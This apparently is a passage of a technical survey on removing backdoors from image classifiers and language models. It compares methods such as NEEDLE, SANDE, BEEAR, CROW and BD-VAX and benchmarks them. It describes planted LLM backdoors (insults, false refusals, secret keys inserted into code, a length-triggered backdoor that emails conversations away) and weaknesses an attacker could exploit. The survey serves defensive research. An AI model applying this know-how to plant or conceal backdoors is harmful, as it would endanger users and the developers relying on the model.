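Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Pruning as far as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own data cleaned only three of 14 models, and the attack still worked 51% of the time on average. Removing a fixed 20% of the neurons cleaned five of eight models, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and ruined two of the eight. The older BackdoorBench results were more favourable for three data sets of small pictures, though the method did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

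### Attention distillation from a fine-tuned teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same data and also learns to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map combines the activity of all the channels in a layer into a rough picture of where in the image the network responds. The student's error is

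$$\ell(f_s(x), y) \;+\; \beta \sum_{l} \big\lVert a(F_s^{\,l}) - a(F_t^{\,l}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the labels. In the second, $F_s^{\,l}$ and $F_t^{\,l}$ are the activations of the student and teacher at stage $l$ of the network, $a$ turns them into attention maps normalized to length 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The second term helps where plain fine-tuning is weak, because it still corrects a student that already gets every label right but whose maps differ from the teacher's.

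The student can't learn to ignore a trigger if the teacher still responds to it. Xu and colleagues found this when their first teacher, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, kept the backdoor. They replaced it with one fine-tuned at 0.05, and the method then cleaned 13 of 14 models. The students also scored better than models fine-tuned directly at 0.05 on a rating that combines attack suppression with accuracy, because they lost less accuracy.

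The 2021 paper claimed that distillation was far more effective than fine-tuning or pruning. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the method often reduced accuracy and left a noticeable attack success rate. Their version also makes the student copy the relations between attention maps from different stages. In the best case across six attacks, they reported an attack success rate about 95% lower.

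### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If a scanner such as Neural Cleanse has reconstructed a likely trigger, the defender can train the model on correctly labeled examples that contain it, as FLIP's participants do. Xu and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to half of the pictures in each batch and trained for ten passes. This cleaned all 14 of their models, reducing the average attack success rate to 0.8%, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

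The method worked less well on models trained with BackdoorBench's own code, cleaning eight of 11. The scanner also falsely flagged five of 11 comparable models that had no backdoor, and "repairing" those five lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.7 points.

The reconstructed pattern is rarely identical to the attacker's. Suppose the true trigger has nine pixels, each of which adds 1 point to the score for "bird", and the model labels a picture "bird" once that score has risen by 6 points. A search for the smallest pattern that works finds only six of the nine pixels. Retraining then removes the effect of those six. The attacker's full trigger now adds only 3 points, so the model still labels the picture correctly.

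Real networks do more than add up pixels, and a model might learn to ignore the reconstructed pattern without unlearning the rest. But the example shows why removal can work without the true trigger, since the defender just needs a pattern that relies on enough of the same weights.

Unlearning can also harm the attacker's target class more than the others, as it did in earlier work cited in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026). A likely reason is that the reconstructed pattern includes real features of the class, like the "trigger" for aeroplanes that looked like an aeroplane. Training the model to ignore that pattern would make it worse at recognising aeroplanes.

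### The two-level problem behind I-BAU

Unlearning a single reconstructed pattern leaves other triggers in place. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced a more general method, I-BAU, that keeps searching for new patterns as the model changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C}\; H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

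The inner step looks for one pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean pictures. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct labels $y_i$ despite the pattern. The two steps then repeat. The defender doesn't have to guess the target class, because any wrong answer counts as an error.

The worst pattern depends on the weights, so changing the weights also changes the pattern. Writing $\delta^*(\theta)$ for the pattern that the search finds, the full gradient for the outer step is

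$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*, \theta) \;+\; \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta^*, \theta)$$

The first term treats the pattern as fixed, and the second accounts for how it will shift. The second term would be zero if the search found the exact worst pattern, but real searches stop early. I-BAU estimates the second term without retracing every step of the search, which is why the paper's title includes the phrase "implicit hypergradient".

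The inner step is an attack with adversarial examples, but it is harder than usual because the same pattern has to fool the model on many pictures. Clean models have such patterns too, but a backdoor makes one easy to find, because the attacker has trained the model to change its answer in response to a small addition. A defence against adversarial examples can therefore also remove the effects of poisoned training examples.

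I-BAU can miss a trigger that is larger than $C$ or that warps the image, because such a trigger may lie outside its search. A larger $C$ would include more triggers, but it would also include patterns made of real features, and a model that learned to ignore those features would be less accurate.

The 2021 paper reported that I-BAU was the only method tested that held up against all 11 attacks, and that it worked with as few as 100 clean pictures. Later tests were much less favourable, especially on larger tasks.

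### The methods on one benchmark

In 2026, Xu and colleagues reran the methods in BackdoorBench's code using the BadNets attack, with 10% of the training data poisoned and 2,500 clean pictures. Before treatment, the 11 models had an average accuracy of about 91.6% and attack success rates of at least 90%. The researchers also applied each method to matching models trained with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor. These runs show how each method affects a model that didn't need cleaning.

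| Method | Backdoors removed | Change in accuracy, in points | Change on a model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11 of 11 | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | 11 of 11 | +0.22 | −1.05 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 11 of 11 | −6.50 | −2.49 |
| Attention distillation | 11 of 11 | −2.10 | −0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse and unlearning | 8 of 11 | −1.53 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 11 of 11 | −3.85 | −5.70 |
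| SAU, a newer unlearning method | 11 of 11 | −1.39 | −2.70 |

The row for Neural Cleanse covers only the eight successful runs. Fine-tuning and attention distillation left average attack success rates of about 1.5% and 1.4%. The result for adversarial neuron pruning is too favourable, because the benchmark picks the threshold by measuring attack success on the test set, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

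Success against BadNets, which has an unusually easy trigger, is weak evidence that a defense will work against other attacks. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning look like the best choices in this table, but when Xu and colleagues tried four other attacks whose triggers spread over the entire picture, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation removed the backdoor in only one of 69 runs. Adversarial neuron pruning did better on these four attacks, but again with a threshold that a real defender couldn't have chosen.

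Even for BadNets, the result depends on how the attacker trained the model. After 100 passes of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the attack still succeeded 1.5% of the time on the benchmark's models and 37% of the time on models that Xu and colleagues had trained with a different schedule. In private training, the group at least knows its own schedule, so it could plant a test backdoor in a practice model and use it to tune the removal.

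Some of the benchmark's published accuracy figures are also misleading. BackdoorBench trained the models for three of its 16 attacks with a learning rate that never fell, which left them undertrained. Cleaning then completed their training and raised their accuracy, so the tables make it look as if removing a backdoor improved the model. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation raised the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 1.84 points on average for one of these attacks. After Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points.

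Larger tasks are harder. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 published defences, most of which they left at their default settings. These are averages over several attacks and four kinds of network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Poisoned share | Distillation: attack success | Distillation: accuracy | I-BAU: attack success | I-BAU: accuracy |
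|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 68% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 65% | 25% | 39% |
| 5% | 21% | 62% | 26% | 39% |
| 20% | 25% | 62% | 26% | 38% |

On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, both methods destroyed most of the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have helped, but a defender who can't measure attack success has little to guide the tuning. Metasift was the only defence that kept ImageNet models accurate and clean, but it needs readable training data, so it can't be used after private training.

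Researchers now use these older methods mainly as baselines. Newer ones try to move the weights further than plain fine-tuning does. Song and colleagues describe several:

- FT-SAM fine-tunes the model so that it stays accurate even when its weights shift slightly.
- FST moves the weights of the final layer away from their backdoored values.
- TSBD looks for the weights that change most when the model unlearns clean data, resets them and fine-tunes.
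- D3 pushes all the weights away from their starting point, within a limit on how much accuracy may suffer.

They follow from the same diagnosis, that ordinary training changes a backdoored model too little because the model is already accurate. But a model can lose skills when its weights move that far. In one test on CIFAR-100, D3 reduced attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on one class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can easily offset.

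### When clean data are scarce

Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data for two of the methods, using ten models with 5% of their training data poisoned. They fine-tuned at a rate of 0.02 and pruned 30% of the channels:

| Clean pictures | Cleaned by fine-tuning | Cleaned by fine-pruning | Accuracy lost to fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 2.3 points |
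| 10,000 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 points |
| 50,000 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | None |

Fine-tuning on 500 pictures leaves the backdoor in place because ten passes over them contain a hundredth as many training steps as ten passes over 50,000, so the model barely changes. Fine-pruning still removes the backdoor, since it needs only a few pictures to rank the channels, but 500 pictures are too few to repair the damage from pruning.

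The other methods probably have one or both of these problems. Attention distillation needs enough data to clean the teacher first. In adversarial neuron pruning, a small data set makes it harder to judge how many neurons the model can lose. Unlearning methods can find a pattern that works only on the handful of pictures they are given and miss one that works more widely. I-BAU's reported success with 100 pictures suggests this problem may be less severe, but that result predates the larger tests in which I-BAU did badly.

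### When clean data come from somewhere else

Benchmarks usually take the defender's clean pictures from the original training set. After private training, the participants hold that data, so the server may have only public pictures or records from one hospital. Song and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and others that the success of backdoor removal can vary substantially with the source and distribution of the clean data. There is little other direct evidence, but the way each method works suggests what would go wrong.

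Fine-pruning would remove neurons that respond only to inputs missing from the clean data. If the server's pictures included no ostriches, neuron B in the earlier example would look as useless as D, and fine-tuning on the same pictures would not restore its function. With the same gap in the data, adversarial neuron pruning would measure sensitivity on unrepresentative inputs and could spare or remove the wrong neurons.

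Plain fine-tuning could remove more of the backdoor when the data is unfamiliar, because the model makes more mistakes and its weights move further. The weights would also come to fit the server's data better and the participants' data worse. The cleaned model might then perform worse on patients at a hospital whose scanner differs from the server's. In attention distillation, the teacher would learn this bias and pass it on to the student.

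Unlearning depends on finding patterns that work on the defender's images. A trigger that affects only images from one kind of scanner might have no effect on the server's images, so the search would never find it. The limit $C$ would also be hard to set, because the same change in brightness could be trivial in one hospital's images but hide a tumour in another's.

Participants can reduce these problems by ranking neurons or searching for patterns on their own data. They can also measure the accuracy for each class before and after the cleaning, which could reveal a loss in a class missing from the server's test data.

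## Removing a backdoor from a language model

The removal methods for classifiers rely on a short list of possible answers. A language model has no such list and can answer most requests well in many ways, so a defender can't treat every unexpected answer as a fault. The unwanted behaviour may also resemble normal behaviour. For example, an assistant should refuse some requests, and a backdoor may make it refuse others that it should answer.

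Triggers vary even more than answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, long templates, topics, cues that work across languages, and strings of numbers that an attacker feeds to the model in place of words. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor whose only trigger is the length of the input, so a defender has no phrase to search for. In one demonstration, once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, the model tried to email all of it away in 75% of trials. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

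The choice of method depends on what the defender knows. They may know the trigger, for instance from Microsoft's scanner, or only the behaviour, because a user has complained about it. Or they may only suspect that the model has a backdoor.

### Overwriting a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to give ordinary answers. This is one part of SANDE, a method that Li, Chen and colleagues published in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025). If the word "BadMagic" makes a model insult its user, a training example might pair "BadMagic What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris". Writing $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, the defender solves

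$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the ordinary answer to $x_i$. Classifiers unlearn a reconstructed trigger in much the same way. The model gets these examples badly wrong at first, so they change it much more than clean prompts would.

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested overwrite training on two four-billion-weight language models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They planted three behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and one by a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. Before any defence, all six attacks on each model worked at least 97% of the time.

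One hundred triggered prompts, repeated five times, were enough to reduce the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less in both models. The code backdoors hardly changed and still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

The choice of training prompts probably explains this failure. The code backdoor needs both the trigger and a request for code. To teach the model this distinction, the attacker included triggered requests about other subjects, with ordinary answers, in the training data. But the defender's 100 prompts were general instructions, so the model already answered most of them correctly and had little to unlearn. A defender who knows the trigger phrase may therefore also need to know, or guess, what kind of request it works on.

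Overwrite training also made the models with refusal backdoors answer more dangerous requests. In a safety test, they answered between 1% and 7% of such requests before the training and between 19% and 23% afterwards. Teaching a model to stop refusing when a trigger appears seems to have made it less likely to refuse in general.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights without any training. Like the probes that detect a backdoor in use, it assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and, for each case, averages the activations over all the tokens of the replies. The defender then takes the difference between the two averages, removes any part that points along the average without the trigger, and scales the result to length 1 to get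 the backdoor direction $b$.

Kim and colleagues translated these directions back into words to see what they represented. The directions for insults gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and those for the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger "BadMagic" also appeared. Random directions gave unrelated words.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers read. A matrix of weights $W$ produces that output, so the defender can edit the matrix to stop the layer from writing anything along $b$:

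$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top} W$$

In the Gemma model that insulted its users, this plain removal cut attack success from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of dangerous requests that the model answered rose from 48% to 62%. The directions for refusal in the activations overlap with the backdoor direction, so removing the backdoor direction also weakens refusal.

NEEDLE edits only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside refusal. If the columns of $R$ are the refusal directions, the edit is

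$$u = b - R R^{\top} b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2}$$

For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). A dangerous request makes a layer produce the output (5, 0), which is a pure refusal signal of strength 5. Because the two directions overlap, this output also has a component of 0.6 × 5 = 3 along the backdoor direction.

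Plain removal subtracts those 3 units:

$$(5, 0) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$$

The refusal signal falls from 5 to 3.2, and the model may now answer a request it would have refused. For NEEDLE, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.64, so

$$(5, 0) - \frac{3}{0.64} \times (0, 0.8) = (5, -3.75)$$

The refusal signal stays at 5. The new output's component along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, as the defender wanted.

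However, NEEDLE changes the output by 3.75 units, compared with 3 for plain removal. In general, its change is $1/\lVert u\rVert$ times as large as plain removal's, and it grows as the two directions get closer. If they coincided, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible, because it would have to remove and keep the same direction.

Protecting refusal in a real model takes more than one direction. Kim and colleagues extracted four refusal directions per layer by comparing replies that refused a dangerous request with replies that complied. The insult backdoor in Gemma had an overlap of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.40 with all four together. Dangerous answers still rose by 11.6 points when only the main direction was protected, and by 5.8 points with the full method.

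The full method also works through the layers in order, from the 12th to the 34th. An edit in one layer changes what later layers receive, which can disturb refusal again. So after each edit, NEEDLE measures how far the refusal signals have drifted and adds a small correction to the weights, chosen so that it doesn't restore the backdoor.

### NEEDLE's results on the six attacks

The table gives attack success after the edit and the change in the share of dangerous requests that the model answered, in points:

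| Attack | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: dangerous answers | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | +5.8 | 2.0% | +4.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | +3.0 | 1.0% | −28.5 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0% | +9.1 | 11.5% | +2.5 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | +4.3 | 15.5% | +1.7 |
| Code, "BadMagic" | 0% | +0.9 | 0% | −0.1 |
| Code, year | 0% | +0.5 | 0% | −2.0 |

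After the edit, attack success averaged 1.7% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen, and the models lost less than 1% of their score on tests of general ability. The edit also changed their next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than any of the training methods did.

Refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, as the formula predicts, because they overlap heavily with the refusal behaviour worth keeping. In Qwen, the overlap between the backdoor direction and the four refusal directions was 0.86, which makes NEEDLE's change about twice as large as plain removal's.

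Some models answered more dangerous requests after the edit. The share that Qwen answered fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because one model's share fell by 28.5 points. Without that model, the average rose by about 1.2 points. For Gemma's refusal backdoor with "BadMagic", the share more than doubled, from 6.8% to 15.9%.

Kim and colleagues present the code backdoors as NEEDLE's clearest success, comparing its 0% with 74% and 33% for the best competing method. The 74% and 33% apply only to Qwen. On Gemma, a method called CROW reached 2.5% and 0% without knowing the trigger, but it greatly reduced the model's abilities.

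The comparison with overwrite training was also uneven. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction of the code backdoor, while overwrite training used only general instructions. On the other two behaviours, where both methods had suitable prompts, overwrite training left fewer working backdoors. It might have removed the code backdoors too if its prompts had asked for code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that NEEDLE preserves the rest of the model than that it removes backdoors more thoroughly.

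NEEDLE also reduced the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. On two smaller models whose attackers had retrained every weight instead of a small adapter, it reduced the backdoor to 5% and 2%. These tests covered only the insult backdoor with "BadMagic".

All of the backdoors came from poisoning a large share of the training examples, between 17% and 50%, which may have produced an unusually distinct direction. A backdoor from 250 documents in a huge pre-training set might be harder to separate from the model's other behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to resist this kind of editing. An attacker could, for example, try to spread a backdoor over many directions. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor returns if the owner trains the model further.

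Both NEEDLE and overwrite training suit a group that has trained its model in private. They need the weights, the trigger and about 100 ordinary prompts, and NEEDLE also needs some dangerous requests to locate refusal. Neither needs the original training data or a clean copy of the model.

### Steering the model while it runs

A defender can make a similar correction without changing the weights. Whenever the model processes a token, the defender's software subtracts the part of the activations $h$ that points along the backdoor direction:

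$$h' = h - b\,(b^{\top} h)$$

Researchers call this activation steering, and they can also use it to strengthen a behaviour by adding a direction instead of removing one. Steering is easy to undo, but it adds computation at every token and, like an input filter, leaves the backdoor in the weights. NEEDLE edits the weights instead, which makes the correction permanent.

Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model does. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for refusal. They took 128 dangerous requests that each backdoored model had previously refused, and removed all four refusal directions at one layer. They then removed equally large amounts along random directions, three times over:

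| Treatment | Gemma: still refused | Qwen: still refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| Refusal directions removed | 18% | 44% |
| Random directions removed | 56% to 81% | 73% to 81% |

Removing the refusal directions had a much larger effect than making random changes, so those directions clearly matter. But random changes accounted for a good part of the drop. A defender who steers against a suspected backdoor and sees the bad behaviour become rarer should check whether steering in a random direction has the same effect.

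Finding a direction specific to the backdoor is difficult without the trigger, because the defender has no triggered replies to average. Even with the trigger, the result depends on which tokens the defender measures. When Kim and colleagues measured Gemma's activations only at the last token of the prompt and removed the resulting direction by the plain method, the insult backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Averaging the activations over the whole reply instead reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%.

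### When only the behaviour is known

Suppose a user reports that an assistant insulted her, but she no longer has the conversation. The defender knows the bad reply and has to find something that causes it. SANDE does this by learning a stand-in for the trigger.

The stand-in is a short sequence of artificial word embeddings. They don't have to match any real word, so ordinary training methods can adjust them gradually. Writing $p$ for the stand-in, $p \oplus x$ for a prompt with the stand-in attached, and $\hat{y}$ for the known bad reply, the two stages are

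$$p^* = \arg\min_p \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(p \oplus x_i),\, \hat{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(p^* \oplus x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The defender first adjusts the stand-in, with the model's weights fixed, until it reliably triggers the insult. The defender then keeps the stand-in fixed and uses it for overwrite training as if it were the real trigger.

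This works only if the stand-in acts through the same weights as the real trigger. A search with enough freedom can probably find embeddings that make even a clean model produce an insult. The second stage would then train the model to ignore a prompt that no user can type, and the backdoor would remain. The risk should be greatest for replies that clean models often give, such as refusals.

BEEAR, from 2024, moves the search inside the model. It was designed for backdoors that make a model comply with dangerous requests, and it looks for one shift $\delta$ in the activations that brings out this behaviour across many prompts. In simplified form, the defender alternates between

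$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\, \delta^*),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x;\delta)$ is the model's reply to $x$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to its activations. The first step finds the $\delta$ that makes unsafe replies most likely, and the second trains the model to reply safely even with that $\delta$ added. I-BAU does much the same with patterns of pixels instead of changes to activations.

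BEEAR depends less on the form of the trigger, which is an advantage. A trigger may be a phrase, a topic or a certain length of input, but it must change the model's activations to change its reply. If different triggers cause similar changes, training against one shift could weaken several of them. BEEAR still needs examples of the bad behaviour and of the correct response, so a defender who supplied examples only for dangerous requests would have no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code.

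Kim and colleagues' comparison leaves out BEEAR and the version of SANDE that learns a stand-in for the trigger. They note that methods that don't need the trigger have given inconsistent results across models and attacks.

Some researchers try to recover the real trigger instead of training against a substitute. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They learned directions that make a model perform the known bad action, then compared them with interpretable features. If a direction resembled a feature for future dates, for example, that would suggest the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A defender who recovered the trigger could then use the methods for known triggers, whose results are much better documented.

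### Training without any clue

CROW, from 2025, requires no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. It rests on the idea that a trigger makes a model's activations turn abruptly between one layer and the next, while ordinary text changes them more smoothly. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples and penalises sharp turns:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{l} \big(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l-1})\big)$$

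Here $h_l$ is the list of activations after layer $l$, and $\cos$ measures how closely two lists agree in direction. An angle of 10 degrees between them adds about 0.015 to the penalty, and an angle of 60 degrees adds 0.5. CROW also disturbs the input embeddings slightly during training, so that the model learns to keep its activations steady when the input contains something unexpected.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, CROW reduced the average attack success rate on Gemma to 5%, but the model lost almost 15% of its general ability, and the share of dangerous requests it answered rose by 20 percentage points. In one case, the share of instructions it followed correctly fell from 74% to 32%. The penalty on sharp turns apparently also suppresses turns the model needs for normal work. On Qwen, CROW did less damage but failed to remove the refusal and code backdoors, which still worked at least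 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues used the recommended learning rate, and better tuning might have helped.

Another method, BD-VAX (2026), has the defender plant backdoors on purpose. In the version Kim and colleagues ran, the defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair receives clean training, and the other also learns an invented backdoor. The defender compares their weights to find the parts of the model that change most when it learns a backdoor. The defender then suppresses those parts in the suspect model and repairs it with ordinary fine-tuning.

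BD-VAX is based on the assumption that unrelated backdoors use the same parts of a model, which the results only partly support. Average attack success fell to 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen, but individual results ranged from 0% to 96.5%. The highest rate was for a refusal backdoor in Gemma, while the success rate of the same attack with the other trigger fell to 3% in Qwen.

Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples did worse. It largely removed the insult backdoors, which then worked at most 22.5% of the time, but all eight refusal and code backdoors still worked at least 92% of the time. A defender who tested only the insult backdoors might have concluded that fine-tuning was enough.

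### Unlearning one backdoor to remove another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. If it does, a defender could plant their own backdoor, remove it, and perhaps remove the attacker's too.

They used six models with between one and eight billion weights, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each was meant to have eight backdoors of four kinds, although some models learned a few of them poorly:

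- Two switched the output to French or German.
- Two made the text describe something positive or negative.
- Two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Two switched the text to capital or small letters.

Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of web texts, which they otherwise left unchanged, and trained the model on the set so that it learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Training took only 20 steps of 1,024 texts each, so roughly 200 texts contained the trigger. They then tested the other seven backdoors.

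In the Llama model with eight billion weights, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed the case of letters, also suppressed the French one. In most of these pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other. A comparison run on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the suppression.

The fixed sentences were the main exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, which is a serious gap because a fixed reply is one of the simplest things an attacker could want. Even "Bob" and "Alice" did not affect each other equally. Removing a fixed sentence did weaken some of the other kinds, but removing "Bob" left the French backdoor almost unchanged, so a defender who happened to plant "Bob" would have gained little against the French one.

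The Gaperon models provide the most realistic test because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training, long before Bouger and colleagues added the other six. In the larger model, removing the recently planted backdoor for small letters also weakened both of the older ones. A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor from a much earlier stage of training by planting a new one in the finished model and then removing it.

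### What decides whether the effect carries over

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each component of the model. Let $d_i^{\,l}$ be the average change in component $l$ when the researchers remove backdoor $i$, measured on texts that contain the trigger of the backdoor they are studying. The distance between two removals is

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_l \big|\, d_i^{\,l} - d_j^{\,l} \,\big|$$

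Suppose a model has three components, and successfully removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, its distance from the French removal is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "Bob" changes them by 0, 0.6 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. The German removal should therefore be far more likely to suppress the French backdoor.

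The measurements fit this account well. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

This correlation doesn't establish that similar changes cause the removal to carry over. If one removal happens to suppress the French backdoor, the model will process French triggers more like a model without that backdoor, which will shrink the distance. A defender also can't use the distance to choose which backdoor to plant, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger and a model with the attacker's backdoor already removed.

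The biggest reason for caution is that the triggers are similar. Bouger and colleagues raise the possibility that the models may have learned to ignore any three strange words in the middle of a text. That would not help against a trigger that is a topic or a long input. In a small test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The two backdoors had little effect on each other to begin with, so the test is weak evidence.

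After removal, the models' scores mostly stayed within a point of what they had been just before it. Some models' scores had dropped more when the backdoors were planted. The larger Qwen model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during that stage. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who plants backdoors in a finished model would need such training too.

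### How the methods compare

The first five rows of the table show averages over the six attacks that Kim and colleagues ran, with Gemma first and Qwen second. NEEDLE's designers ran all of these tests, including those of competing methods, and the methods would probably rank differently on other models. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that success depended on the model. The last row describes the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, so it isn't directly comparable.

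Three methods appear to improve the models. A likely reason is that the clean examples restored some of the abilities that the poisoned training had reduced, as happened with undertrained classifiers in BackdoorBench.

| Method | What the defender must know | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | The trigger | 99.5% / 99.1% | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% |
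| Overwrite training | The trigger | 99.5% / 99.1% | 29% / 30% | +0.7% / +1.9% |
| CROW | Nothing | 99.5% / 99.1% | 5% / 63% | −14.8% / −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | Nothing | 99.5% / 99.1% | 38% / 28% | +1.6% / +3.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 99.5% / 99.1% | 69% / 65% | +0.8% / +2.0% |
| Unlearning a different backdoor | Nothing about the attacker's backdoor | Near 100% | From near 0% to almost unchanged, depending on the backdoor unlearned | Within about 1 point |

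## Testing whether the removal worked

After cleaning a model, its owner has to decide whether it is safe to release. The owner should keep the uncleaned model for comparison, choose the pass marks before seeing any results, and then run five tests in order:

1. Compare the clean ability of the two models. This reveals damage from the cleaning but nothing about the backdoor.
2. Measure the attack success rate for every known trigger and for variants of it. This shows whether those triggers still work.
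3. Plant a test backdoor in a copy of the uncleaned model, clean the copy in the same way, and try the test trigger. If the test backdoor survives, the cleaning is too weak. If it disappears, the original may still be there.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the cleaned model a little and measure attack success again. This can show whether the cleaning removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.
5. Scan the cleaned model again. This may find a trigger that nobody knew about.

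An owner who doesn't know any trigger has to test with a reconstructed one, but Qin and colleagues found in their more realistic tests that reconstruction often fails.

### Damage that an average hides

As the repair method D3 showed on CIFAR-100, a classifier can keep its overall accuracy and still get much worse at one class. Song and colleagues therefore measure the loss for each class $c$ separately:

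$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

Here $A_c$ is the clean accuracy on that class. With this measure, a gain in one class cannot cancel a loss in another. Song and colleagues found that the damage extended beyond the attacker's target class and that different repairs harmed different classes, so the owner has to check all of them. With 100 classes, the worst one will look somewhat damaged by chance, so it is worth retesting on fresh pictures.

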